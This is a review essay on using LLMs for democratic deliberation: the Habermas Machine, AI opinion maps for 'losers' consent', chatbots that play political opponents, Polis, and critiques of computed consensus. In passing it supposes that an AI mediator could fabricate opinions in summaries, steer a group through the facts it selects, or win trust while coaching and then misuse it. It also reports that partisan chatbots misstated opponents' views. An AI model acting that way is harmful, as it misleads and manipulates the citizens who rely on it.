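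However, the developers tested only groups of up to five. With thousands of people, a statement that everyone can accept may have almost no content, and nobody could easily check whether the LLM had made up some of the opinions in its summary. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process for ten clusters of tables and finally for the whole group. Residents could then check the statement from their own table. The review also warns that people might exaggerate their views to move the statement closer to their position once a real decision depended on it.

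### Agreement on a false statement

None of the machine's six steps checks whether an opinion is true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design set this question aside to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. Fair mediation therefore cannot correct a misperception that the whole group shares. If the residents wrongly believe that cheap filters remove all the lead, even a perfectly fair mediator will produce a statement recommending those filters, and the residents will like it.

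The review proposes several remedies. Before the group meets, each participant could question an AI about the subject and test their assumptions, much as people did in the conspiracy dialogues. The AI could search the web or use only a set of documents that people on all sides had approved. Participants could also write notes on each other's factual claims, and the machine could select the notes that won broad approval. As with Community Notes, a true note that one side dislikes might never appear.

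These remain proposals, and adding facts creates new risks. An AI that chooses which facts a group sees can steer the group towards a conclusion, and one that coaches people individually may win their trust and then misuse it. In a deliberative poll, the moderator has to hide their opinion, and experts from opposing sides have to approve the briefing. An AI adviser would need similar checks, which would offset some of the expected savings.

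### Accepting defeat and understanding opponents

Even after a good discussion, many decisions leave some people on the losing side. Political scientists call the losers' willingness to accept the result "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase this consent by letting people hear from those who disagree with them.

In one system, an AI interviews people aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. An LLM then predicts how much each person would support a proposal and places everyone on a map. Users can click on people across the range of opinion and listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 181 participants to be interviewed or not, and to use the map or not. All faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.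 People who used the map considered the decisions more legitimate, reported more trust, and felt they understood others better. They did not consistently become more curious about people with other views or more willing to engage with them.

The decisions were not binding, and the paid online participants had little to lose. People may be less willing to accept a vote that raises their taxes. Losers' consent is also valuable only if the procedure deserves their consent, and a moving recording could make people accept an unfair decision as easily as a fair one.

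Other researchers have had people talk to a chatbot instead of a political opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans estimated the other party's views on buying environmentally friendly products, talked for ten minutes to an LLM playing a typical member of that party, and estimated again. Their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from answering the same questions twice.

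The chatbots were not accurate. Real Republicans averaged 3.7 on the scale, where higher numbers mean more concern for the environment, while the Republican chatbot scored 3.1. It still helped Democrats because they had guessed even lower, but a Democrat whose guess was already accurate might have been misled. In a separate experiment with 1,104 Democrats, most of the added warmth was gone within a week.

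Simulated opponents may be most useful as preparation for real ones. On average, people considered three minutes of conversation with a real opponent about as unpleasant as almost ten minutes of thinking about their own death, and three minutes with a chatbot about as unpleasant as five. After a short talk with a chatbot about immigration, 67 percent of people chose a conversation with a real opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61 percent of people who had chatted about cats and dogs.

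### Can a computer find consensus?

Some critics think that these tools misunderstand what consensus is. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has used often. Participants submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that every group tends to support. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his organization gave up Polis after one trial because it could see no connection between the statements the software presented as a consensus. He thinks people reach consensus only by talking in person.

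Connor calls such results "illusions of consensus" and expects LLMs to make them more convincing, because an LLM can turn scattered votes into a fluent statement that nobody worked out with anyone else. The objection is strongest against Polis, which does not analyze what the statements mean. The Habermas Machine takes people's reasons as input and lets them criticize and reject its drafts. But its users do not argue with each other either, so they may agree to the same statement without learning how to settle their next dispute.

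A related criticism is that computed consensus leaves out organized politics. Members of parties, unions and campaign groups develop shared aims, bargain with rivals they will meet again, and punish politicians who break promises. In Minnesota, for example, a coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, although its allies in the state senate had only a one-seat majority. The French climate convention had no comparable power over the president once it had reported, whereas in Ireland campaigners were ready to win votes for the assembly's recommendation.

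Tessler and colleagues cite the 20 years that doctors, patients and other Americans spent revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which produced a fairer and widely praised system. They consider the delay the process's one serious limitation, which AI might remove. A critic could answer that the people involved accepted the compromise partly because they had spent years learning what the others could not give up. But patients died while waiting, which is a strong reason to move faster, and AI might shorten the drafting without replacing the bargaining.

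Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that LLMs can strengthen informal public debate, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account, but should not be used in formal decisions. They reviewed projects in which LLMs summarized opinions, combined them, moderated discussions or stood in for people by predicting their preferences. In one, 84 percent of participants said that a statement the system had assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally well. Lazar and Manuali's objection would hold even if such predictions were perfect. They argue that taking part in a decision has value in itself, and that people with conflicting interests need a procedure they can all see is fair. Counting ballots meets that need because anyone can understand it, but few people can check how an LLM arrived at a prediction.

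The Habermas Machine's developers also say it should offer proposals for people to accept or reject, not make binding policy. The harder cases fall between these two roles. A ministry that receives 50,000 comments on a planned law might ask an LLM for a two-page summary. The minister would still make the decision, but an argument the summary left out would have no more influence than if nobody had sent it.
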